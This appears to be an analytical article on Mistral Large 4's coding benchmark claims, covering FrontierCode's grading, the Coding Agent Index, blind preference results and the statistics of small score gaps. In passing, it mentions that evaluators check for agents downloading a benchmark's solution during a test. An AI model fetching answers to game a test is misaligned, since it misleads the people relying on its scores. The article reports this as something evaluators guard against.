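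Cognition's numerical evidence comes from its own analysis of agents' attempts at the first version of FrontierCode, before it changed the tasks and added blocking criteria. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on other leading benchmarks, counting both bad solutions that pass and good ones that fail. Elsewhere in the same post, they give 81% as the reduction in wrongly accepted solutions alone, compared with SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark that relies only on tests.

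A more direct check would be to show maintainers a new batch of agents' code changes without the grades, ask which they would merge, and compare their answers with the grades. Lu and colleagues don't report such a test. They quote maintainers who praise the benchmark, but those maintainers helped build it. FrontierCode is probably closer to maintainers' judgments than benchmarks that only run tests, but the evidence doesn't show how often its grades match those judgments.

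Large 4's FrontierCode score of 19.7% is also not an estimate of how many of its everyday changes a maintainer would accept. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares pull requests meant to make open-source software faster. Maintainers merged 54.4% of those from agents and 73.3% of those from humans. Even the agents' rate is higher than Opus 5.5's 46% on FrontierCode, probably because Cognition chose difficult tasks, while everyday pull requests include many easy ones.

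### What private tasks gain and cost

Terminal-Bench's tasks, solutions and tests are public, with copies elsewhere online. Artificial Analysis's judge can catch an agent downloading a solution during the test, but it can't easily detect whether the model saw that solution in its training data.

Keeping FrontierCode's prompts and rubrics private reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the repositories are public. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's own change. In the other 20%, or about 26 tasks, the two are apparently the same, so a model trained on later versions of the project may have had the answer in its training data. The integrity checks would miss this because they test for agents that fetch a solution.

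The drawback is that outsiders can't check the grading. Anyone can read the jsonschema example and argue that the zero was too harsh, but they can't do the same for the 132 tasks in version 2.0. If a blocking check rejects good solutions, Cognition and the few organisations it works with are the most likely to notice.

Cognition also has a stake in the results. Besides Devin, it makes a coding model, SWE-2, which it trained from the open weights of Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises SWE-2's score on FrontierCode 1.1. Outsiders can't verify that the team that trained SWE-2 had no help from the team that wrote the tasks.

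The published scores show no obvious favouritism towards SWE-2. In Cognition's comparison of eight models, SWE-2 dropped from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. Its lead over Kimi K3 barely changed, from 5.8 points to 6.2. If SWE-2 had memorised the old tasks, that lead should have shrunk.

Artificial Analysis's scores for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra closely match Cognition's, which is good evidence that Cognition reported those scores accurately. But Artificial Analysis used Cognition's tasks, tests and rubrics, so any mistake in them affects both sets of results.

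Keeping the tasks private probably does more good than harm for ranking models. An unreasonable blocking check tends to lower every model's score, whereas leaked answers would help only the models that had trained on them. Privacy is a bigger problem for interpreting the absolute scores, because people who can't see the tasks can't tell how much of the missing 80% in Large 4's score comes from bad code and how much from strict grading.

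## Is it the best open-weight coding agent?

Large 4 was level with or just behind the best open-weight coding agents on the day Mistral released its weights. It scored 48% on the Coding Agent Index, slightly below GLM-5.3. In a blind comparison, human graders preferred Large 4's answers to those of GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models. Six days after the release, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is almost certainly a stronger coding agent than Large 4 or GLM-5.3.

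### How the Coding Agent Index is built

The index is a plain average of three benchmarks: one for changing code in a software project, one for working at a command line, and one for answering questions about code. Artificial Analysis gives each agent three attempts at every task and averages the results, so an agent that succeeds once gets a third of the credit.

The index weights the benchmarks equally although they differ in size, so a single task counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. In late October the benchmarks very probably had 100, 66 and 124 tasks. If so, solving one more terminal task in all three attempts would raise the index by half a point, while answering one more question would raise it by about a quarter of a point.

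Artificial Analysis published eight versions of the index between May and November 2026. These are the last three:

| Version | In use | Code changes | Terminal work | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | September to October | DeepSWE 1.1, 113 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA, 124 tasks |
| 2.0 | October to November | FrontierCode 1.1, 100 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, 124 tasks |
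| 2.1 | Since November | FrontierCode 2.0, 132 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.1, 66 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, 124 tasks |

Mistral published its 48% score on 29 October, so it can't be from version 2.1. It is very likely from version 2.0, but the version history gives months without days, so there is a small chance that it is from the last days of version 1.5.

### What SWE-Atlas-QnA asks

Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI models, wrote the questions in SWE-Atlas-QnA. To answer one, an agent has to trace how the code in a repository works and explain its behaviour. The agent isn't supposed to fix the code, and it fails if it changes any file under version control.

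A user might ask the agent why some customers of an online shop receive two confirmation emails for one order. The agent searches for the code that sends the email and finds that a queue hands the job to a worker program. If the worker doesn't report back within 30 seconds, the queue gives the same job to a second worker. The mail server sometimes takes longer than that, so both workers send the email. The shop's software checks for duplicates, but it records an email only after sending it, which is too late to stop the second worker.

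"The queue repeats the job" would be correct but incomplete. The grading rubric might also require the agent to identify the time limit, explain that the first worker is still busy and say why the duplicate check fails. The 124 questions have 1,306 criteria in total, an average of about 10.5 each, and an answer must meet all of its criteria to pass.

Requiring an agent to meet every criterion is demanding. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would pass only 60% of the questions, and one with a 90% chance would pass 35%. Real pass rates should be somewhat higher, because an agent that misreads the code tends to miss several criteria at once.

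The "AA" in the newer name marks Artificial Analysis's changes to the grading. The company reworded 127 criteria to make the verdicts more consistent and replaced the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which votes five times on each criterion. Until July, agents also received partial credit for the criteria they met. The same agent may therefore have different scores in different months.

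Artificial Analysis publishes the questions and the judge's settings, so outsiders can check the grading, which they can't do with FrontierCode. But model makers can also train on the questions. Terminal-Bench is public too, so they can train on two of the index's three components.

### Where GLM-5.3 could get its lead

Mistral calls GLM-5.3 "the leading open-weight model" on the index but plots its score without printing the number. In whole percentages, the smallest possible lead over Large 4 is 49% to 48%. Mistral does print both models' Terminal-Bench scores, and from these it is possible to work out what the other two components must add up to:

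| | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3, if it leads by one point |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 48 | 49 |
| Sum of the three components | 144 | 147 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41 | 40 |
| Left for FrontierCode 1.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 103 | 107 |

GLM-5.3 would need a combined four points more than Large 4 on the code changes and the questions. It probably didn't gain them on the code changes, since it was 1.9 points behind Large 4 on FrontierCode 2.0 in Mistral's chart. If it was equally far behind on version 1.1, it must have been about six points ahead on the questions, which is seven or eight questions out of 124. So GLM-5.3 probably leads because it is better at explaining code.

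This is only an inference. Models can change places between versions of FrontierCode, as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did in Cognition's results. The scores are also rounded, so a lead of 49% to 48% could be anything from almost zero to almost two points.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 has a larger gap to close. It scored ten points below Large 4 on Terminal-Bench, which lowers its index score by 3.3 points relative to Large 4's. Even to finish third with 46%, two points behind Large 4, it would need the same 107 points as GLM-5.3 on the other two components, code changes and questions. It would therefore have to beat Large 4 on those two combined.

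### "Best" and "effectively tied"

In its release post, Mistral calls Large 4 the "best open-weight model for coding" and later describes it as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3 on the index, where it trails slightly. Both can be true if "best" refers to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, where Mistral's charts show Large 4 in first place by 1 point and 0.4 points. But those leads are also effectively ties if the small deficit on the index is one.

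The index is a better basis than Terminal-Bench alone for a general claim about coding agents, because it covers three kinds of work and Terminal-Bench makes up a third of it. It supports calling Large 4 joint best among the models in Mistral's chart, which leaves out MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Terminal-Bench result supports a narrower claim about command-line work. Mistral points out that Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, which is a reason to choose it but doesn't make its work better.

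In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, published in Fortune on the day of the release, Nolan (2026) reported that Mistral says Large 4 narrowly tops all other open models on the Coding Agent Index, and that Mistral's figures show a tie with GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mistral's own post has the results reversed, with the narrow lead on Terminal-Bench and the tie on the index.

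The post is the more reliable source, since Mistral had no reason to give up a first place it held. Perhaps the two claims were swapped, or Mistral briefed journalists with slightly different figures before it published.

Closed models led the Coding Agent Index on 28 October, with Claude Opus 5.5 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### What Surge's graders preferred

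Mistral also published results from Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI models. Graders compared two models' answers to the same coding prompt, without knowing which model had written which, and chose the one they preferred:

| Opponent | Preferred Mistral Large 4 | Preferred the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 44% |
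| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 78% |

These margins look far more convincing than a one-point lead on a benchmark, but the chart doesn't give the number of prompts or graders. Those numbers matter most for the DeepSeek comparison. If every prompt produced one independent judgement, distinguishing 56% from an even split at the usual 95% level would take roughly 270 prompts, while 64% would take about 50. Each row adds up to 100%, so either the graders had to pick a winner or Mistral excluded ties or divided them.

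Mistral doesn't say alongside the chart who commissioned the comparison, but it was probably Mistral itself. Maier describes an earlier Surge comparison, in which the preview came second of five models behind Claude Opus 5, as an example of figures that come from Mistral or from evaluations it commissioned. Even with blind grading, which stops graders from favouring a familiar name, a company can choose prompts that suit its model or publish only the comparisons that turn out well.

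The graders also seem to have ranked the Chinese models differently from the index, where GLM-5.3 is the leading open model. Large 4 won less often against DeepSeek than against GLM-5.3, which suggests that graders would have preferred DeepSeek to GLM-5.3 in a direct comparison. A standard method for converting win rates into a single scale of strength estimates that they would have done so about 58% of the time.

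One possible reason is that the two tests measure different things. Mistral writes in its caption that graders compared "answers" but doesn't mention whether they ran the code. Someone reading two answers side by side can judge how clear and sensible they are, but may miss a bug that an automatic test would catch. On the Coding Agent Index, an agent may work for hours with tools before anyone grades the result.

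The Surge results are decent evidence that people liked Large 4's coding answers best out of four open-weight models. They are weaker evidence of which model to trust with a long, unsupervised task.

### The cybersecurity half of the claim

Nolan quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, calling Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index contradicts the cybersecurity claim. The index tests whether a model can find and reproduce vulnerabilities in a codebase, then patch them without breaking anything else. Large 4 scores 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 with 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56%. GLM-5.3 Flash scores 50%, and the other three open models score between 34% and 41%.

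Stock may have been thinking of one test within that index, in which the model reproduces a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patches it. Maier reports that Large 4 scored 82% on this test and that Mistral calls this the highest score of any model. But Large 4 ranks first partly because Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and some other top closed models refuse the task and so earn almost no points.

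### After the release

Large 4's 48% is not comparable with scores on the current index, because Artificial Analysis replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with the much harder version 2.0 in November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 had scored about 25 points lower on version 2.0 than on 1.1 in Cognition's tests. A similar drop for Large 4 would lower its index score by about eight points, to around 40%.

Version 2.1 of the Coding Agent Index could also change the order of the open models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 28% when Artificial Analysis ran it on FrontierCode 2.0, eight points more than Mistral's chart shows for Large 4. If that difference holds in the index, DeepSeek would make up 2.8 of the 3.3 points it loses to Large 4 on Terminal-Bench. Large 4's rank on version 2.1 therefore can't be inferred from its rank in October.

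Z.ai had launched GLM-5.4 by 23 November, according to *Coding Models Index*, a website that lists the models behind coding agents. GLM-5.4 has an unusual design that runs the same 28 layers twice. Z.ai published the weights of its predecessor, GLM-5.3, which Large 4 hadn't clearly beaten. If Z.ai does the same for GLM-5.4, Large 4 will have a newer open-weight competitor.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the more serious problem for Mistral's claim. Artificial Analysis treated a promise to publish the weights as enough to make a model open-weight. By that standard, Kimi was already a stronger open rival on the day Large 4 came out. If the weights must be available to download, Kimi didn't qualify until 4 November.

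Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Large 4 by 26 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by about six on FrontierCode 2.0. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) gives Kimi's FrontierCode score as 25.5%, while Large 4's score comes from Mistral's chart. The harnesses probably differ, but if those gaps carried over to the Coding Agent Index, Large 4 would need to lead by 32 points on the questions about code to tie.

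## Are the gaps between the leading models large enough to matter?

The gaps at the top of the charts are far too small to rank the models. Large 4 leads by one point on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 0.4 points on FrontierCode 2.0, and trails by about a point on the Coding Agent Index. The 13-point gain over the preview is much stronger evidence of a real difference, and luck can't plausibly explain the 35-point lead over Meta's Muse Spark Open.

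### Why a score depends partly on luck

The 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are a sample of the many that people could have written. A different 66 would have raised some models' scores a little and lowered others'. This sampling error would exist even if a model always got the same result on the same task.

The standard error (SE) measures its typical size. For tests where each task is a pass or a fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

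SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a model's score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks the model passes and n is the number of independent tasks. A model that could pass half of all possible tasks would have a standard error of 5 percentage points on a test of 100. About 95% of the time, it would score between 40% and 60%, which is within roughly two standard errors of its true ability. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

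Three attempts at one task give less information about an agent than one attempt at each of three different tasks. If an agent can't read sheet music, it will fail a sheet-music task the first time, and two more failures add almost no information. Failures on a database task, a proof and a design task would reveal much more. For this reason, Miller warns against counting repeated answers as separate questions.

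Repeated runs do help average out luck, which can be considerable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each agent did this 52 times with GLM-5.3 and 52 times with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. GLM-5.3 did better on average, but comparing one run of each would have put the smaller model ahead 28% of the time.

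### One point and 13 points on Terminal-Bench

With 66 tasks, one percentage point is about two-thirds of a task, or two of the 198 attempts. If a model's three attempts at a task always agree, there are only 66 independent observations, and the standard error for a score of 41% is √(0.41 × 0.59/66), or 6.1 points. If all 198 attempts are independent, the standard error is 3.5 points.

The true value is probably in the upper half of that range. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 software tasks. The scores had 95% margins of error of 3.3 to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks, but only 0.4 to 1.9 points from rerunning the same tasks.

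A gap between two models has a larger standard error than either score, because both scores can be off. If the errors are independent, it is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). These are the results for Large 4's 41%:

| Compared with | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (40%) | 1 | 4.9–8.5 | 0.1–0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (31%) | 10 | 4.8–8.3 | 1.2–2.1 |
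| Large 4 preview (28.3%) | 12.7 | 4.7–8.2 | 1.5–2.7 |
| Kimi K3 (21%) | 20 | 4.5–7.9 | 2.5–4.4 |
| Muse Spark Open (6%) | 35 | 3.9–6.7 | 5.2–9.0 |

The smaller standard errors assume that attempts are independent, and the larger ones assume that attempts always agree. By convention, a gap of about two standard errors counts as statistically significant, because equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 5% of the time.

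Two equally good models would differ by at least one point in more than four out of five such comparisons, so the lead over GLM-5.3 is no evidence that Large 4 is better. A lead as large as the one over the preview would arise by chance between less than 1% and 12% of the time, depending on how independent the attempts are.

The evidence for the 13-point gain is stronger if the question is only whether the release did better on these 66 tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that the choice of tasks then no longer matters, which leaves only random variation between runs. The standard error from that variation is at most 4.7 points, the figure for fully independent attempts. The gain is therefore at least 2.7 standard errors, so something other than luck almost certainly raised the score. That could include a change of harness as well as the extra training.

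The threshold of two standard errors is too low when searching a whole chart for differences, because more comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%.

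Mistral's chart has six models besides the preview, which makes 15 pairs. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% significance level by 15, which raises the threshold to about 2.9 standard errors. Large 4's lead over Muse Spark Open easily exceeds that threshold. Its lead over Kimi K3 may exceed it too, but its 10-point lead over DeepSeek doesn't, even if the attempts are independent.

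Such ties are common. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) tested all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on the 89-task Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found no significant difference in any pair.

### Comparing the models task by task

The calculations so far treat the two models' errors as independent, although both models worked on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise both scores and leave the gap much the same. A paired comparison accounts for this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error from those differences.

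Wang made paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores was about the same as that of a single score. On Terminal-Bench, this would be 6 points instead of 8.5, and somewhat less with three attempts per task. The gain over the preview would then be at least 2.1 standard errors.

Total scores alone don't show how easily a gap could arise by chance. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the release passes 27 tasks and the preview passes 19. The release might have passed the same 19 plus eight more. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time. But the release might instead have gained 14 tasks and lost six, which would give the same totals. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

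Even the most favourable task-level results would not be strong evidence that Large 4 is better than GLM-5.3. Large 4 passed at most three more attempts. If those were on three different tasks and the models tied on all the others, two equally good models would produce a split this one-sided one time in four, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. By Wang's rule of thumb, a benchmark with one attempt per task would need about 19,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference.

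Vrdoljak and colleagues report a one-point gap between Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Qwen scored higher on 64 of the 100 tasks and lower on 32, but the paired 95% interval for the average difference included zero, running from 2.2 points in DeepSeek's favour to 3.5 in Qwen's. The interval for a 6.5-point gap between two other models excluded zero.

More attempts per task would also help. Wang found that in paired comparisons, luck in the runs usually adds more error than the choice of tasks. This is compatible with the much smaller rerun margins in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. Those margins are for single scores, and pairing removes much of the error that comes from some tasks being harder than others. But many attempts may be needed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation that on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine complete runs and detecting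 a 1-point gain takes about 36.

A paired comparison needs both models' results on every task, from runs with the same settings, but Mistral's charts contain only totals. Terminal-Bench publishes the data from its own version 4.0 runs on Harbor Hub, a public site. Cognition could publish FrontierCode results by task number without revealing the tasks.

### The margins that evaluators publish

Neither Mistral's charts nor Cognition's table of FrontierCode 2.0 scores includes margins of error, and the Coding Agent Index methodology doesn't describe any. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard does include them. Its top two entries are Codex with GPT-5.5 at 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Code with Fable 5 at 83.1% ± 2.0.

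Those margins are probably too narrow for ranking models. Wang criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for calculating its intervals only from differences between runs, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* describes them the same way. For a score of 83.4% on 89 tasks with five attempts each, the binomial formula gives a 95% margin of 3.5 points if attempts at the same task are independent and 7.7 points if they always have the same result.

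### Half a task on FrontierCode

Large 4 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 0.4 points, or about half a task out of 132. The formula gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for each score and 4.9 points for the gap.

These standard errors are upper limits because the formula assumes every result is either 0 or 100%, which gives the widest spread for a given average. FrontierCode gives partial credit, so a solution that passes all blocking checks may get only 70%. More solutions must then pass to reach the same average, and the results lie closer together. If every passing solution got exactly 70%, Large 4's standard error would fall from 3.5 to 2.7 points. Even with three independent attempts per task as well, the lead would be less than a fifth of a standard error.

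The evidence that Large 4 trails the newer DeepSeek model is better. Raschka lists a score of 18.9 for Large 4 in the Intelligence Index's coding category, which weights FrontierCode 2.0 at 60% and Terminal-Bench 4.0 at 40%. If that entry is the one with 25% on Terminal-Bench, its FrontierCode score must be about 15%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 28% on FrontierCode when Artificial Analysis tested it. That 13-point gap is at least 2.6 standard errors, even without pairing the two models' results by task.

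The formula can also give too small an error if tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. FrontierCode's maintainers wrote tasks about their own projects, so many tasks probably share a codebase. Miller found that allowing for such groups could triple the standard error in reading tests with several questions about each passage. The effect on FrontierCode is unknown, but it could weaken the case for DeepSeek's lead and would make Large 4's 0.4 points even less meaningful.

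### One point on the Coding Agent Index

The index averages three benchmarks, so its standard error is one-third of √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃²). Only Large 4's Terminal-Bench score is public. The other two must add up to about 103, and splitting that equally gives:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Large 4's score | Standard error if attempts always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 41% | 6.1 |
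| FrontierCode 1.1 | 100 | 51.5% (assumed) | 5.0 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | 51.5% (assumed) | 4.5 |
| Index | – | 48% | 3.0 |

If GLM-5.3 has the same standard error, the standard error of the gap between the models is 4.3 points, or 2.5 if the attempts are fully independent. A one-point gap is therefore 0.2 to 0.4 standard errors. Because the scores are rounded, the unrounded gap could be almost two points, but that is still less than one standard error. Without a paired comparison, the gap would have to be roughly 5 to 8 points to be statistically significant.

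This calculation assumes that the 48% comes from version 2.0 of the index, that the tasks are independent and that errors are unrelated across benchmarks. It also treats the two models' errors as unrelated, which probably makes the result too large. The equal split hardly matters, because the formula's result changes very little for scores near 50%.

### Errors that more tasks would not remove

A larger benchmark reduces sampling error but not the effect of a different harness or setting. Large 4's scores of 41% and 25% on Terminal-Bench come from the same 66 tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the gap. Random variation between runs would alone produce a 16-point difference less than once in a thousand times, so the harness or some other setting must account for most of it.

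Other tests show effects of this size. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), MiniMax M3 scored 18 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2 with the OpenCode harness than with DeepAgents. *Benchmarks as Software* reports drops of up to 29.9 points on version 2.1 when an OpenAI model was run with Terminus 2 instead of Codex. More time per task closed that gap, so this problem should matter less in version 4.0, which has an eight-hour limit.

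Chance can also look like a harness effect. One repeat run alone would have led Liu and Han to report a difference between harnesses.

Grading errors are a separate problem. On SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Correcting the results reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking, about as many as were reversed by removing the same share of passes at random. Large 4's lead over GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is so small that one of the tests corrected in version 4.1 could reverse it.

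## Why does it rank eighth among open models overall?

Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the Intelligence Index. In late November 2026 that put it eighth on Artificial Analysis's list of open-weight models, where the top seven scored between 30 and 46. Coding's weight of only a quarter of the index can't fully explain this rank, because Large 4 scores lower in that quarter than its average in the other three.

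### What the index measures

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October. It has four categories, each worth 25%, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine evaluations in them:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Carry out professional assignments and hand in the files | 91 | 15% | Yes |
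| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automate business processes in online software | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions from a long document | 100 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code changes that a maintainer would merge | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at a command line | 66 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research work at a command line | 70 | 15% | No |
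| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 1,000 | 10% | No |

Most of these scores are the percentage of tasks the model gets right, but the benchmarks define "right" differently. An answer in GDP.pdf has to meet every criterion in its rubric. An agent in AutomationBench-AA gets no credit for a task if it breaks one of the rules it was given, even if it finishes the task. In AA-Omniscience, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding invented answers counts for 5%. AA-Briefcase uses Elo, the chess rating system, which turns the results of many head-to-head comparisons into one number per model.

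The index consists mainly of English text. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages and promotes its ability to locate objects in images, but those strengths add little or nothing to its score.

### Why the preview fell from 38 to 25

Four overall scores for Large 4 are in circulation:

| Version of Large 4 | Version of the index | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 4.3.2 | 38 |
| Preview | 5 | 25 |
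| Release, high effort | 5.0.1 | 26 |
| Release, medium effort | 5.0.1 | 23 |

Mistral Large 4's score of 38 from Artificial Analysis dates from the preview's launch. According to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the preview tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and was one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It ranked 64th among 225 entries. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were ahead of it.

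Three weeks later the preview had 25 points, but the index had changed. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists ten evaluations for version 4.3. For version 5, Artificial Analysis dropped three of them: GDPval-AA (office work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts). It added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, and revised HLE, CritPt and AA-Omniscience. The new and revised evaluations together make up 65% of the index.

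The two added benchmarks are very hard for open models. Artificial Analysis found that most open models score under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and the best one with published weights at the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, scores 13%. Large 4's FrontierCode score in the index appears to be about 15%. If Large 4 scored no higher than DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench-Science and the rest of the index still averaged 38, the two benchmarks would have lowered the total to between 29 and 31. They can therefore account for more than half of the 13 points the preview lost.

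Other open models fell by similar amounts. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, including Meta's Muse Spark Open, which went from 39 to 25. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. These figures are second-hand, because Le Fil IA is a French site where AI agents summarise other outlets' articles, in this case one from ActuIA. However, its score of 25 for the Mistral Large 4 preview matches Artificial Analysis's own page.

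The Coding Agent Index score also fell when the test changed. Mistral reported 49.8% for the preview in its October announcement, and the release scores 48%, even though its Terminal-Bench score is 13 points higher than the preview's. The preview's result included 61.7% on DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis then replaced with FrontierCode 1.1.

### What the extra training added

The preview scored 25 and the release scored 26 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis's page for Mistral's models. Only these two scores allow a fair comparison, because they come from the same version of the index. The three extra weeks of reinforcement learning therefore added about one point overall, give or take rounding.

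That is surprisingly little for a model that gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the Coding Agent Index. The same gain in the Intelligence Index should have added 1.3 points to the overall score. But the release scores only 25% on Terminal-Bench in the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis uses a plainer harness. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 devancé d'un point par Muse Spark Open* (2026) gives the preview's score as 27% in the older version of that index.

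The 27% and the 25% very probably come from the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, so they are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two sets of weights. A two-point loss on 66 tasks could easily be noise, but a measured loss would be very unlikely if the true gain were 13 points. The extra training therefore probably didn't make Large 4 much better at terminal work in every harness.

### The seven models ahead of it

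Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of its comparison of open-weight models, had this order on 22 November:

| Place | Model | Company | Country | Score | Parameters (total / active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 46 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion |
| 2 | Hy4 | Tencent | China | 35 | 774 billion / 50.2 billion |
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | China | 33 | 552 billion / 16 billion |
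| 4 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 | 753 billion / 40 billion |
| 5 | Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 | 594 billion / 17 billion |
| 6= | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 | 1 trillion / 42 billion |
| 6= | Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | InclusionAI | China | 30 | 560 billion / 25 billion |
| 8 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 | 1.1 trillion / 52 billion |

Six of the seven open models ranked above Mistral Large 4 are Chinese. The exception is Inkling 2 Small. According to Maier, Mistral's model card describes Large 4 as the best open-weight model from the West. That claim was out of date by 17 November at the latest, when Inkling 2 Small was already on the list with 31 points.

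Size doesn't explain the ranking. DeepSeek's model has about half as many parameters as Large 4 and uses less than a third as many for each token, yet it scores seven points higher. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly larger than Large 4.

Large 4's rank depends on the date and on which models are compared. Five days earlier, it was seventh in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of the same list, which didn't yet include Tencent's Hy4. Both editions show one model per company, and not always the strongest. Alibaba's only entry is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that scores 20, although the company also has a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Meta and the Chinese developers StepFun and MiniMax are missing.

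Those omissions may explain why Maier, writing on 9 November, gives Large 4 the same score of 26 but ranks it tenth of 23 models. He doesn't name the models, but they were probably open ones. At least seven closed models scored above 26, as did Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3, so a ranking that included the main closed models would have put Large 4 eleventh or lower.

One possible explanation is that the best models from Alibaba, StepFun and MiniMax also rank ahead of Large 4. Added to the six models ahead of it on 17 November, they would make nine and put Large 4 tenth. Their scores on a related measure, the Progress Index, make this plausible. The index estimates a model's general ability from many evaluations and is meant to stay comparable over time, even when the evaluations change. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*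 showed twelve entries by this measure, including models from all three companies. Every entry was Chinese, and Large 4 wasn't among them.

Most of these models also score close together on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 341 points and Hy4 had 327, but the other ten entries were all between 318 and 324, so a small difference can move a model several places.

### Would a heavier weight for coding help?

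Doubling the weight of coding would lower Large 4's overall score, even though Mistral promotes it mainly as a coding model. Raschka gives its coding score as 18.9. Coding counts for a quarter of the overall score, so it contributes 4.7 of Large 4's 26 points. The other three categories contribute about 21 points, so their scores average about 28.

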